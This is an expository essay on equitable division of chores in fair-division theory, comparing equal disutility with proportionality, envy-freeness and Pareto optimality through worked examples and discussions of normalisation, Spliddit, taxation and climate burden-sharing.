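# Equitability in Fair Division: Giving Everyone the Same Disutility

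## What equal disutility means

Fair division is the study of how to split something among people who value its parts differently. Most of the literature concerns things people want, such as a cake, an inheritance or a piece of land, but the same questions come up with things people would rather avoid, such as housework, costs or night shifts. A division of burdens is *equitable* when everyone bears the same disutility, meaning that each person finds her own share exactly as bad as the others find theirs.

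Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores*, give two very different examples of work that has to be shared. Housemates divide the cooking, cleaning and repairs, and the members of a climate treaty divide the work of producing clean energy, cutting emissions and doing research. In both cases, the parties differ in what they find hard. One housemate would rather cook than clean while another prefers the reverse, and countries have strengths in different fields. If everyone had the same dislikes, we could work out an equal division by adding up numbers from a single list. Because dislikes differ, each party has its own list, and "equal" needs a careful definition.

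### Agents, burdens and disutilities

The *agents* are the n parties who receive shares. M is the set of all burdens, and A_i is agent i's share. Each burden must go to exactly one agent. Goods can often be left unassigned, since an unwanted good can be thrown away, but a burden such as washing a floor still has to be done even if nobody is assigned to it.

Each agent i has a disutility function c_i, where c_i(S) measures how bad it would be for agent i to bear the set of burdens S. Zero means that she does not mind at all. The number can stand for money, time or general dissatisfaction. *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy* (2025) uses the same set-up and, like most work in the field, assumes that disutility is *additive*, meaning that the disutility of a share is the sum of the disutilities of its tasks.

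Additivity fails when two errands lie on the same route, so that doing both is little worse than doing one, or when the fifth hour of scrubbing is worse than the first. But it lets an agent facing ten tasks state just ten numbers, instead of judging each of the thousand or so different shares those tasks can form.

An example with two people and two tasks shows how this works. Ana hardly minds task one and hates task two. Ben dislikes both tasks, task one somewhat more.

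| | Task one | Task two | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's disutility | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Ben's disutility | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Both totals are 100. Disutilities with the same total are called *normalised*, and the total chosen for each person greatly affects which division counts as equal.

We also need to know whether the tasks can be split. An *indivisible* task goes entirely to one agent. Several agents can share a *divisible* task in fractions that add up to one, and an agent who takes a fraction s of it bears s times her disutility for the whole task. Peterson and Su (2009) argue in *N-Person Envy-Free Chore Division* that divisibility is not a far-fetched assumption for chores. Two people can each mow part of a lawn, and they can divide most other jobs by the time spent on them. Some tasks, such as chairing a meeting, have to go to one person, and the problem is much harder for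 those.

### Finding the equal split

A division is equitable if

c_i(A_i) = c_k(A_k) for all agents i and k.

The left side is agent i's disutility for her own share, and the right side is agent k's disutility for his. The comparison does not depend on agent i's disutility for k's share.

Ana and Ben might naturally start by each taking the task that he or she minds less. Ana does task one and bears 10, and Ben does task two and bears 40. Neither would want to swap, but Ben's burden is four times Ana's. If they exchange tasks, Ana bears 90 and Ben 60. If one of them does both tasks, that person bears 100 and the other nothing. So this problem has no equitable division if the tasks are indivisible.

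Splitting a task changes that. Suppose Ana keeps task one and also takes over a fraction s of task two, which leaves Ben with 1 − s of it. Her disutility is now 10 + 90s and his is 40(1 − s). Setting the two equal gives

10 + 90s = 40 − 40s, so 130s = 30 and s = 3/13.

Each of them then bears a disutility of 400/13, or about 30.8. If task two takes thirteen hours, Ana does three of those hours and Ben does ten. A division with equal disutility would exist with other numbers too. *Equitable Allocations of Mixtures of Goods and Chores* (2025) lists as a known result that equitable divisions always exist when the items are divisible.

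In this case, the equal split raises total disutility by about 11.5, from 50 when each person did the task they minded less to about 61.5. It moves 3/13 of a task from Ben, who rates the whole task at 40, to Ana, who rates it at 90. Ben's disutility falls by 9.2, while Ana's rises by 20.8. Someone who looks only at the total would reject this change, but someone troubled by the gap between 10 and 40 might well accept it. However, adding Ana's 10 to Ben's 40 already treats their numbers as points on one scale. The equal split rests on the same assumption, so the total is not a neutral standard for judging it.

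### Three other standards

Equal disutility has competitors. *Proportionality* sets a ceiling for each agent separately. With n agents, nobody should bear more than one n-th of what the whole job would cost her:

c_i(A_i) ≤ c_i(M)/n for every agent i.

For Ana and Ben the ceiling is 50 each. The division into 10 and 40 passes, and so does the equal split at 30.8.

A division is *envy-free* when no agent would find another's share less bad than her own:

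c_i(A_i) ≤ c_i(A_k) for all agents i and k.

The same function c_i appears on both sides. When Ana has task one and Ben has task two, Ana compares her disutility of 10 with the 90 she would have from Ben's task, and Ben compares his 40 with the 60 he would have from Ana's task, so neither wants to swap.

*Pareto optimality* concerns waste. A division can satisfy a fairness standard and still put tasks in the hands of people who find them needlessly costly, as *On the Incompatibility of Weighted PROPX and Pareto Optimality for Indivisible Chores* (2026) points out. A division A is Pareto optimal when there is no other division B with

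c_i(B_i) ≤ c_i(A_i) for every agent i, and a strict inequality for at least one.

The simplest way to give Ana and Ben equal disutility is to split each task in half, but this is not Pareto optimal. Ana bears 5 + 45 and Ben bears 30 + 20, so each bears 50, and both would be better off with the division that gives each 30.8. That division is Pareto optimal because no other division would help one of them without hurting the other. Pareto optimality does not require the smallest total. Giving Ana 10 and Ben 40 has a lower total, but Ben would be worse off than at 30.8.

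Here are the divisions in the example that bring out the differences, with the equal split in the second-to-last row.

| Ana does | Ben does | Ana bears | Ben bears | Equitable | Proportional | Envy-free | Pareto optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task one | Task two | 10 | 40 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Task two | Task one | 90 | 60 | no | no | no | no |
| Both tasks | Nothing | 100 | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
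| Half of each | Half of each | 50 | 50 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Task one and 3/13 of task two | 10/13 of task two | 30.8 | 30.8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 10/13 of task two | Task one and 3/13 of task two | 69.2 | 69.2 | yes | no | no | no |

The third row shows that a Pareto optimal allocation can be very unfair. Ana does everything, but no change could help her without giving Ben something to do.

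### Whose feelings, about which share

In the last row of the table, Ana and Ben have exchanged the shares of the row above. Their disutilities are still equal, at 69.2 each, but each would prefer the other's share. An equitable division can leave everyone envious because equitability compares Ana's disutility with Ben's, while envy depends on how each person compares the two shares.

Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, describe two viewpoints in the literature. In the first, an agent compares her own share with another share and should prefer her own. In the second, a planner compares the agents' levels of happiness and tries to make everyone equally well off. Hosseini, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, call these comparisons *intrapersonal* and *interpersonal*. Envy is intrapersonal because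 it involves one person's feelings about different shares, while equitability is interpersonal because it involves different people's feelings, each about a different share.

The distinction determines who can check a division. Ana can tell whether she envies Ben by judging his tasks by her own dislikes, without knowing how Ben feels. *Fair Orientations* (2026) makes a similar point when separating envy from the other standards, noting that envy can be verified because each agent has an evaluation of the other agents' shares. To check equal disutility, somebody has to collect a number from Ana about her share and a number from Ben about his, then trust that a 30 from one means the same as a 30 from the other. If Ben doubled all his reported disutilities, he would envy Ana in the same divisions as before, but a different division would equalize their reported disutilities.

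Like envy-freeness, proportionality and Pareto optimality rely only on each person's own valuations. Proportionality compares a person's share with her own view of the whole, and Pareto optimality compares her share in one division with her share in another. Equitability is the only one of the four standards that needs a common scale for comparing different people's disutility. That is a serious drawback, but the common scale lets equitability address a concern that envy-freeness and proportionality miss. A manager who hears that Ben suffers four times as much as Ana may think this matters, whether or not Ben would want to trade places.

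### From cakes to chores

Peterson and Su credit Hugo Steinhaus, who published on it in 1948, with the classical question of how to cut a cake fairly when the guests like different parts of it. Equitability goes back to a 1961 paper by Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier, and envy-freeness, which Hosseini and colleagues trace to Foley, came a few years later. Martin Gardner appears to have been the first to state the chore problem, which is about dividing burdens, in his 1978 puzzle book *aha! Insight*.

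*Finding maxmin allocations in cooperative and competitive fair division* (Dall'Aglio and Di Luca, 2011) recounts two results by Dubins and Spanier about the division that makes the worst-off guest as well off as possible. They showed that such a division exists for any completely divisible cake, and that it is equitable if any piece that has some value for one guest has some value for all of them. If there were two guests and one had more than the other, moving a thin sliver from the larger share to the smaller one would make the worst-off guest better off, so the original division could not have been the best one. The condition ensures that the sliver is worth something to the guest who receives it. If two guests care only for icing and a third cares only for sponge, the third gets all the sponge and is happier than the others, but giving them some of it would not make them any better off.

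Turning a statement about goods into one about burdens starts with a change of sign. Hosseini and colleagues write v_i(S) for the value of a set of items S, which is negative for chores, and define disutility as c_i(S) = −v_i(S). "Equal utility" then becomes "equal disutility", but inequalities reverse. "At least one n-th of the value" becomes "at most one n-th of the disutility", and maximizing the smallest utility becomes minimizing the largest disutility.

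For goods, researchers often accept a division that would be fair if one good were removed from the better-off agent's share. For chores, Freeman and colleagues instead remove a chore from the worse-off agent's share, because hers is the one with too much disutility.

Proofs don't carry over to burdens as easily as definitions do, so each one has to be checked separately. The sliver argument does carry over. If Ben bears more disutility than Ana, moving a thin slice of his work to her lowers his disutility and raises hers very little, so the larger of the two falls. This holds even if Ana doesn't mind that piece of work at all, so the argument doesn't need Dubins and Spanier's condition when it is applied to burdens.

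Other methods for dividing goods fail when applied to tasks. One well-known method is to choose the division with the largest product of utilities. If we write Ana's and Ben's disutilities as negative utilities, the sensible assignment of whole tasks gives (−10) × (−40) = 400 and the reverse gives (−90) × (−60) = 5,400, so this method selects the division in which each person does the task they hate more. Choosing the smallest product doesn't help either, because the smallest product is zero, which results from giving all the work to one person.

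Peterson and Su faced a subtler obstacle in preventing envy over chores. In the classic cake procedures, a player who sees one piece as the largest can trim it until it ties with the next, so that she still has a favourite left if someone else chooses first. The group sets the trimmings aside for later. With chores, a player wants the smallest piece and has to add work to it to create a tie. The procedure must therefore build up reserves of work for the players in advance, then distribute whatever they do not use. Peterson and Su's method for chores is more complicated than its counterpart for cake, although it may need fewer cuts.

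*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) compares two rules for dividing items that can be split, and concludes that the Egalitarian rule is the more practical one for burdens. The Egalitarian rule aims to equalise utilities, each measured against the agent's own utility for the whole. The Competitive rule works like a market in which everyone has the same budget. With burdens, the same problem can have several competitive solutions, and a small change in the disutilities can make the outcome jump. The Egalitarian rule works the same way for burdens as for goods. It gives each agent a single level of disutility, which changes smoothly as the reported numbers change.

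## Putting different people's disutilities on one scale

If Ben doubles both his figures, to 120 for task one and 80 for task two, the same divisions are envy-free, proportional and Pareto optimal as before, but the equal split changes. Ana still keeps task one and takes over a fraction s of task two, and the equation is now

10 + 90s = 80(1 − s), so 170s = 70 and s = 7/17.

Ben's part of task two falls from 77% to 59%. Ana and Ben now each bear a disutility of 47.1 on the reported figures, but on the original figures Ana bears 47.1 and Ben 23.5. How much work each person does depends on the scale, so anyone who wants to equalise disutility has to settle the scale first.

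With additive disutilities, Ana's choices determine her figures up to a constant factor. If she is indifferent between doing task one nine times and doing task two once, her figures for the two tasks are in the ratio 10 to 90. Doing nothing counts as zero, so the only missing information is an exchange rate between her unit and Ben's. A group of n people needs n − 1 such rates. Ana's choices between shares cannot reveal one, because she would make the same choices if her figures were 20 and 180 instead of 10 and 90.

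### What equality needs to compare

Social choice theory studies how to get from individual preferences to a collective decision. In 1970, Amartya Sen set out the standard way to identify what information a rule needs, which is to ask which changes to people's utility numbers should leave the collective decision unchanged. If we may stretch each person's numbers separately, as Ben did, then comparisons of who is worse off are meaningless. Sen showed that in this case Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies, even if the numbers measure strength of preference, so any rule for ranking outcomes that meets a few mild conditions lets one person dictate the ranking.

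Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977, and Kevin Roberts in 1980, worked out which rules become possible as more comparisons between people are allowed. Equal disutility requires comparing *levels*, as in "Ana is worse off than Ben", and so does leximin, the rule that gives priority to the worst-off person. Adding up disutilities requires comparing *differences*, as in "this change hurts Ana more than it helps Ben". These requirements are distinct, because squaring everybody's disutility would keep equal burdens equal but could change which division has the smallest total. If disutilities are additive and share a zero, though, one exchange rate per pair of people makes both levels and differences comparable.

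Much of the theory of fair allocation avoids such comparisons and uses only each person's ranking of bundles. Thomson (2007) surveys this work in *Fair Allocation Rules*. He argues that one can say much more about concrete allocation problems this way, but grants that people's judgments about distribution often involve comparing utilities. A manager troubled by the gap between 10 and 40 is making such a comparison and needs a source for those numbers.

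### Costs, points and multipliers

Sometimes a common unit already exists. If several firms share a clean-up, each firm's disutility is roughly its bill, which an auditor can check. Hours work as a common unit for colleagues who work at different speeds but mind the work about equally. But hours don't measure how much each person dislikes the work, which is often the reason for asking people about their disutilities.

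Money can measure dislike if we ask each person what she would have to be paid to do a task, but her answer also depends on how much money she has. Moulin (2003), in *Fair Distribution*, makes this point about auctions, which give opera seats to the keenest fans only if the bidders are similarly wealthy. Similarly, if Ana earns more than Ben and asks for twice as much money for the same unpleasantness in a chore, her figures become 20 and 180, and Ben's share of task two rises from 77% to 91% because he is poorer.

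A second method gives everyone the same number of points to spread over the items. Spliddit, a free website that Ariel Procaccia and Jonathan Goldman launched at Carnegie Mellon University in 2014, used this method for goods. *Making the World Fairer* (Shah, 2017) explains that each participant divides 1,000 points among the things to be shared. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) used the site's data up to June 2025, in which each person's values always add up to 1,000. Researchers collect preferences in a similar way. For one dataset in *Putting Fair Division on the Map* (2025), 572 crowd workers spread 100 points over ten items, such as a map and a pocket knife, according to how much they would value them on a desert island.

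For burdens such as housework, each person would spread 100 points over the tasks according to how much she dislikes each one. The fixed total normalises the disutilities, so nobody gains by multiplying all her figures by ten. But someone who loathes every kind of housework gets the same 100 points as someone who barely notices it. If the first person has a bad back, the points leave out the most important fact, which is that housework is harder on her overall.

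The points also depend on which tasks are on the list. Suppose a third task is added that Ben doesn't mind at all and that Ana finds as bad as the first two together. Ana's figures are now 5, 45 and 50, while Ben's are 60, 40 and 0. Ben does the new task. The equation for task two becomes 5 + 45s = 40(1 − s), and his part of it drops to 59%, just as if he had doubled his figures. This can be defended on the grounds that Ben has spared Ana something dreadful, but one can also object that he gets to do less of task two in return for doing something he didn't mind. Whoever draws up the list influences the result, so the group should agree on the list before anybody assigns points.

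For chores, Spliddit instead asked for *multipliers*, meaning how many times a person would do one task to avoid doing another once. *Carnegie Mellon Project Divides Everyday Tasks, Expenses* (Spice, 2015) gives examples from the service's launch. Someone who prefers day shifts might accept one and a half or two of them for every night shift, and someone else might wash the dishes three times to avoid mowing the lawn. Most people probably find this easier than handing out points, because it resembles the swaps that colleagues and housemates already make.

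But a multiplier only compares chores for one person, so it can't show whether one person minds a chore more than another does. Spliddit dealt with this by assuming that everyone minds the full set of chores equally. According to Freeman and colleagues, the site set each person's value for all copies of all chores at −100 and calculated the value of each chore from the multipliers. Suppose a rota has five day shifts and two night shifts. For a nurse who counts a night as two days, the whole rota counts as nine day shifts, so a day has a disutility of 11.1 and a night 22.2. For a colleague who counts a night as one and a half days, the rota counts as eight day shifts, so a day has a disutility of 12.5 and a night 18.75. The second nurse appears to mind day shifts more than the first does, though neither was asked how much she minds them.

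Fixing the total is risky when people like some of the tasks. Shah reports that medical practitioners asked for a version of Spliddit in which a doctor could want some call shifts and dislike others. A doctor's likes and dislikes may then almost cancel out, and scaling a total near zero to −100 would turn mild dislikes into enormous ones.

Freeman and colleagues call it natural in practice to normalise disutilities so that everyone has the same total, but none of their theorems requires this. A planner who has good reason to think that the work is twice as hard for one person can set that person's total at 200 instead of 100 and use the same methods.

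### Estimates from outside

Such a planner does more than collect reports. Moulin describes a public authority that judges how well off people are by a measure they are not responsible for. For example, a pregnant woman needs more food than an elderly man to be equally well nourished, and a doctor can establish this without asking either of them how they feel about it.

Taxation is the classic case. John Stuart Mill wrote that "Equality of taxation means equality of sacrifice", by which he meant that nobody should feel more inconvenience from paying than anyone else does. If U is the utility of income, y a person's income and t her tax, every taxpayer should satisfy

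U(y) − U(y − t) = s

with the same sacrifice s. The authority uses a single function U for everybody, so it needs to know only incomes. If U is the logarithm, the condition becomes (y − t)/y = e^(−s), and therefore t = (1 − e^(−s))y. Everyone pays the same percentage.

Other functions give very different results. Suppose the authority has to raise 24,000 from two people with incomes of 20,000 and 100,000.

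| Utility of an income z | Tax on 20,000 | Tax on 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 12,000 (60%) | 12,000 (12%) |
| log z | 4,000 (20%) | 20,000 (20%) |
| −1/z | 1,120 (5.6%) | 22,880 (22.9%) |

Each row is an equal sacrifice under its own utility function. Moulin shows that the tax rate never falls as income rises if and only if z·U′(z) never rises with income, that is, if extra money loses its value at least as fast as under the logarithm. So whether equal sacrifice calls for progressive taxation depends on the shape of U. An outside estimate removes the temptation to exaggerate one's feelings, but the dispute is then about the formula, and the people who pay may find it harder to follow.

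Martino Traxler proposed a "fair chore division" for climate change in 2002. Gardiner's survey *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004) describes it as a proposal to equalise the marginal costs of the countries trying to prevent climate change. Traxler defended it on practical grounds, arguing that no country would have a stronger motive than any other to abandon its share, and that each would be under as much moral pressure as possible to do its part.

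Equal marginal cost, taken literally, can leave countries with unequal disutilities. Suppose that cutting q units of emissions costs one country q²/2 and another 3q²/2, and that together they must cut 40 units. Their marginal costs, q and 3q, are equal when the first cuts 30 units and the second cuts 10, but their total costs are then 450 and 150. To bear equal total costs, they would cut about 25.4 and 14.6 units, at a cost of about 322 each. Equalising marginal costs instead minimises their combined cost, which is 600, compared with about 643 when they bear equal totals.

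Gardiner's objections apply to equal sacrifice more broadly. One is that a country's temptation to defect depends on how much it would gain, and is no weaker when other countries are equally tempted. Another is that if we measured sacrifice by felt loss, we might take a great deal from people who are so badly off that further losses make little difference to them, and spare rich people who are so used to luxury that they suffer from small losses. Philosophers call a related worry the problem of expensive tastes. Traxler avoided this by sorting emissions into subsistence, near-subsistence and luxury, so that rich countries would give up all their luxuries before anyone else had to give up necessities. Gardiner replies that this would require massive action from rich countries before poor ones do anything, which may well be right but is unlikely to produce the stable agreement Traxler wanted.

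*Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* (Dooley, Holz and colleagues, 2021) discusses the value judgments involved in estimating what each country owes. There is some evidence that the choice of measure matters less than one might fear. *Distributive Fairness* used an economic model to compare 15 interpretations of countries' responsibilities and capabilities for seven important actors, and most of the interpretations gave similar results for most of the actors. Any outside body would be sensible to run the same check by computing the division under several defensible measures. If the results are similar, nobody needs to settle which measure is right.

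### What normalising amounts to

Housemates rarely have an outside body to turn to, so they usually end up normalising. This can look like a bookkeeping trick, but with additive disutilities it has a clear meaning. Doing a fraction λ of every task costs person i exactly λ·c_i(M). So if we divide her disutility for her own share by her disutility for the whole, we get the fraction of all the tasks that would be as bad as her share:

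λ_i = c_i(A_i)/c_i(M).

Equalising normalised disutilities means giving everyone the same λ. In the equal split, Ana and Ben each bear 400/13 out of 100, so λ is 4/13. Each finds their own share exactly as bad as doing 4/13 of both tasks, and can check this without knowing how the other feels. When a task can't be split, each person can instead compare their share with a 31% risk of having to do everything. For someone who judges risks by expected disutility, this comparison is equivalent to the first.

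Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler introduced the general idea in 1978 under the name *egalitarian equivalence*. A division is egalitarian-equivalent if every person finds her own share as good, or as bad, as the same reference bundle. Spliddit's method for chores starts from such a division. It first allows tasks to be split and finds the division that gives everyone the same, lowest possible disutility. Freeman and colleagues identify this division as Pazner and Schmeidler's solution.

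This avoids comparing feelings, but we still have to choose the reference bundle. Normalising uses a fraction of all the tasks. We could just as well use a fraction of task one, or of task two, and look for the Pareto optimal division in which both people find their shares as bad as the same fraction of that task.

| Yardstick | Ana does | Ben does | Both find their share as bad as | Ana bears | Ben bears |
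|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task one | 5/6 of task one | The rest of task one and all of task two | 5/6 of task one | 8.3 | 50 |
| Both tasks | Task one and 3/13 of task two | 10/13 of task two | 4/13 of both tasks | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Task two | Task one and 4/9 of task two | 5/9 of task two | 5/9 of task two | 50 | 22.2 |

The last two columns use the original figures out of 100. Ana does well when disutility is measured in units of task one. She hardly minds task one, so her disutility from even a light share of the work equals a large amount of that task. Ben does better when task two is the unit, for the same reason.

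Using the whole list avoids singling out any task. If the tasks can be split, it also guarantees that nobody ends up above her proportional ceiling. We can always give each of n people one n-th of every task, which makes every λ equal to 1/n, and the best equal division can't be worse than that. But equal λs don't mean that two people suffer equally. If Ana finds the entire job a nuisance and Ben finds it a torment, 4/13 of her total disutility is less than 4/13 of his. Normalisation is a reasonable default when a group has no reason to think the work is harder on one member than another. When there is such a reason, as with an illness or a disability, it is better to adjust that person's total openly than to pretend that the points already account for it.

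### Burdens from before

Setting "doing nothing" at zero for everyone assumes that they start level. Perhaps Ben has been cleaning for months while Ana was away. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, study this problem for goods. They give every agent an initial utility, and judge a division by what people have in the end instead of by what they received. The same can be done for burdens by equalising b_i + c_i(A_i), where b_i is what person i bore beforehand. If Ben's earlier work counts for 20 points, the equation becomes

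10 + 90s = 20 + 40(1 − s),

which gives s = 5/13. Ben now does 62% of task two, and both end up at 44.6.

The 20 points are hard to determine. Boehmer and Kreisel assume that initial utilities are known and comparable across agents, but points spread over the new tasks contain no information about old ones. Even with an agreed figure, Ana and Ben will disagree about how much of task two his credit should count for, because 20 points are half of the task to him and two-ninths of it to her. Boehmer and Kreisel found that with this kind of disagreement, a division that is envy-free up to one item once starting positions count may not exist, even when all the items are identical.

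Whether the past should count is a separate question. Moulin distinguishes two reasons for treating people unequally. *Compensation* makes up for disadvantages people did not choose. *Reward* is based on what people did, so veterans may claim more because of past sacrifices, and reckless drivers should pay more for insurance. Ben's months of cleaning could justify either, depending on whether he volunteered.

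Climate negotiators face a version of this in reverse, because rich countries bring mostly past emissions and the benefits of having emitted. Traxler wanted to leave these out. He argued that including them would require countries to agree first on what international justice is, which could delay action indefinitely, and that rich countries would be too tempted to defect. Gardiner objects that poor countries might defect if the past is left out, and that countries could begin without a complete theory of justice. He also finds it far from decisive that rich countries did not know what their emissions were doing, since ignorance does not obviously cancel an obligation to people who have lost their share of a vital resource.

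For smaller groups, it seems reasonable to count earlier burdens from the same shared undertaking, if someone recorded them. For example, people drawing up a rota can count last month's night shifts. A difficult childhood may matter more, but it would be hard to account for in a rota.

### Misreporting

All of this assumes that people answer honestly, but they have little reason to when raw figures are used. If Ben multiplies his numbers by ten, his part of task two falls to 20%, and a larger multiplier would reduce it further. Minimising total disutility instead of equalising it wouldn't discourage him. Moulin considers people whose utilities differ only by a constant factor. With goods, equalising utility gives less to people with large factors, while maximising the total gives them more. With burdens that grow steadily more unpleasant, both principles give less work to people with large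 factors, so inflating one's figures helps under either.

Normalising puts a stop to that kind of exaggeration, but Ben can still change the proportions. Suppose he reports 50 for each task instead of 60 and 40. Then

10 + 90s = 50(1 − s), so 140s = 40 and s = 2/7.

According to their reports, Ana and Ben each bear a disutility of 35.7. That is Ana's true disutility, but Ben's true disutility from doing 5/7 of task two is 28.6, compared with 30.8 if he had reported truthfully. He overstated his disutility for the task he was going to get and understated it for the one he wasn't.

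Ben can reduce his true disutility further, down to about 22.2, by moving his report closer to Ana's 10 and 90. Ana's disutility then rises toward 50 but can't exceed it, because the guarantee of at most 1/n applies to reported figures and so protects anyone who reports honestly, whatever the others report. But if Ben overshoots and reports 5 and 95, he will seem better suited than Ana to task one. He will then get all of task one and 46% of task two, a true disutility of 78.4.

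Ana can also gain by misreporting, and she has even more to gain. If she reports 40 and 60, she does only task one, at a disutility of 10. If each reports the other's true figures, their shares of the tasks are swapped. Each then does most of what he or she hates and bears a disutility of 69.2, although according to the reported figures each bears only 30.8.

The reported burdens always come out equal, so the result can't reveal whether someone lied, but the reports may contain signs of it. A person's figures may move gradually towards those of the others from one round to the next, or rise for whichever task he usually gets. His multipliers may be inconsistent, as when he counts a night as two days and a holiday as two nights, but a holiday as only three days. What people do can also contradict what they reported, as when Ben rates the two tasks equally but picks task two whenever he has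 a free choice. None of these signs proves that someone lied. For example, a person's figure for a task may rise because he has come to dislike it more after years of doing it.

The easiest remedy is to collect everyone's figures at the same time and keep them private. Spliddit took its input in a single round, and Shah suggests that roommates dividing the rent may want to answer truthfully when they don't know each other's preferences. Ben has a similar reason for caution, because he might overshoot. Keeping figures private works better among strangers than among housemates, who usually know what the others can't stand. A group can also occasionally ask people to act on their answers. For instance, it could ask Ben, who claims the tasks are equally bad, to swap part of one for the same part of the other.

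Another approach is to take the figures from other people. Spliddit's tool for sharing credit asks each member of a team to divide 100 points among the *other* members, and uses the answers so that nobody can raise her own credit by misreporting. Colleagues could similarly rate how hard a task is for each of the others. Gardiner cites Thomas Schelling's account of a larger precedent. The countries that received Marshall Plan aid after the Second World War cross-examined one another's claims until they agreed on how to divide the money, with a two-person committee to arbitrate if they couldn't. Peer scrutiny works for needs that others can see, such as a long commute or a bad back, but is much less useful for those they can't, such as a dread of telephone calls.

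Some methods ensure that no one gains by lying, but they work only for narrower kinds of preference. *Strategyproof and Proportional Chore Division for Piecewise Uniform Preferences* (2022) covers people who mind some stretches of the work equally and the rest not at all. Hosseini and colleagues cite a lottery by Sun and Chen (2025) in which even groups can't gain by misreporting, provided that each task has one fixed disutility and every person either has that disutility for it or doesn't mind it at all. Ana and Ben, who rate task one at 10 and 60, don't fit either description.

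## Choosing between equal disutility, proportionality and envy-freeness

After everyone has agreed on a scale and answered honestly, the group still has to decide whether equal disutility is the right goal. Part of that decision is a matter of logic, because some fairness standards imply others and some combinations are impossible.

### Which standards guarantee which

Equal disutility alone guarantees neither proportionality nor envy-freeness. When Ana and Ben each bore a disutility of 69.2, both were above the proportional ceiling of 50, and each would have preferred the other's share. The other standards don't guarantee equal disutility either, since the division with disutilities of 10 and 40 meets all of them.

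Envy-freeness guarantees proportionality when disutility is additive. Ana's disutilities for all n shares add up to her disutility for the whole job, so their average is one n-th of that total. If her own share is no worse for her than any other, it can't be worse than the average. For two people, proportionality also guarantees envy-freeness. If Ana's share gives her at most half of her total disutility, Ben's share would give her at least half, so she doesn't envy him. With three or more people, a share that is better than average can still be worse than one of the others.

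If the tasks are divisible and everyone assigns them the same total disutility, a division that is both equal and Pareto optimal is also proportional, because otherwise everyone would prefer an even split of every task. For two people, it is therefore also envy-free. These guarantees can fail when the totals differ. When Ben multiplied all his figures by ten, the equal split left Ana bearing 81.6 out of her 100.

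The guarantee holds even for tasks that nobody can split, though the proof is different. Thomson reports a result from 1974 that in any Pareto optimal division at least one person envies nobody. If everyone envied someone, we could go from each person to someone they envy until we came back to a person we had already visited. Everyone on that loop would be better off taking the share they envied, so the division would not be Pareto optimal. The person who envies nobody bears at most 1/n of her total disutility for all the tasks. If everyone bears the same disutility and has the same total, then everyone else also bears at most 1/n of their total.

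### A conflict between three people

With three people, a division can give everyone the same disutility and be Pareto optimal, but still cause envy. Suppose Carla, Dev and Eva rate three divisible tasks as follows.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 28 | 30 | 42 |
| Dev | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| Eva | 35 | 35 | 30 |

If Carla does y, Dev does x and Eva does z, each bears 30, which is below the ceiling of 33.3. But Carla would bear only 28 if she had Dev's task, so she envies him.

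If they swapped, Carla's disutility would fall to 28 and Dev's would rise to 35. Carla minds both x and y less than Dev does, but her advantage is larger for y. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is why Carla has to do y to avoid waste, even though she would rather do x.

To see that no other equal division gets round the problem, multiply Dev's figures by 0.9 and Eva's by 0.95.

| | x | y | z |
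|---|---|---|---|
| Carla × 1 | 28 | 30 | 42 |
| Dev × 0.9 | 27 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Eva × 0.95 | 33.25 | 33.25 | 28.5 |

The person who does each task now has the lowest figure for it. The weighted total is 27 + 30 + 28.5 = 85.5, and every other division, including those that split tasks, has a higher total. The original division is therefore Pareto optimal, because a division that helped someone and hurt nobody would have a lower weighted total.

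If everyone bears the same disutility t, the weighted total is (1 + 0.9 + 0.95)t = 2.85t. In any other equal division, the weighted total exceeds 85.5, so t is more than 30 and all three people are worse off. The original division is therefore the only one that is both equal and Pareto optimal, and Carla envies Dev in it.

The group has to give up one of the three standards. Here is one way of giving up each.

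| Division | Carla bears | Dev bears | Eva bears | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla does y, Dev does x, Eva does z | 30 | 30 | 30 | Carla envies Dev |
| The same, but Dev takes over 1/30 of y | 29 | 31.2 | 30 | The burdens are unequal |
| Each does a third of every task | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Everyone could be better off |

If y takes ten hours, the second row moves twenty minutes of work from Carla to Dev. Carla then considers his share as bad as hers, at 29 each. Removing envy here requires only a small inequality, which a group that cares about envy would probably accept.

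Brams, Jones and Klamler (2011), in *N-Person Cake-Cutting*, found the same conflict in dividing a cake among three guests, where the loss is larger. C likes all parts of the cake equally, while A and B prefer the ends, A more strongly. The best equal division gives each guest 40.3% of the cake by their own valuation, but A envies B, whose share A values at 43.5%. Another equal division causes no envy but gives each guest only 38.7%. They also prove that for any number of guests above two, some cakes have no division that is equal, envy-free and efficient, however many cuts are made.

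Brams and colleagues also work out the envy-free division with the highest total value. A gets 42.5%, B gets 33.4% and C gets 45.6%. A stops envying B mainly because B loses a lot, while C, who had no complaint, gains the most. The total rises from 120.9 to 121.6. They suggest that the total could decide between the two standards, and note that in other cases the equal division has the higher total. But adding up the guests' values requires comparing one guest's values with another's, and people often choose envy-freeness to avoid that.

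### Two complaints

In the equal division, Carla can complain that she would rather have Dev's task, and the group can reply that she bears no more disutility than he does. When Ana's disutility is 10 and Ben's is 40, Ben can complain that he bears four times as much as Ana, and the group can reply that he wouldn't prefer her task to his own. Whether we prefer equal disutility or envy-freeness depends largely on which reply we find satisfactory.

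Ben's complaint can be much more serious than in this example. Suppose Ana didn't mind task one at all, and Ben rated both tasks at 50. If Ana did task one and Ben did task two, she would bear nothing and he would bear 50. Neither would gain by swapping, and both would be within the proportional ceiling. So proportionality and envy-freeness limit how much each person bears, but they allow one person to bear a great deal while another bears nothing. Equal disutility doesn't allow this, and it also gives people with influence over the rota a reason to lighten everybody's load, because they can't lighten only their own.

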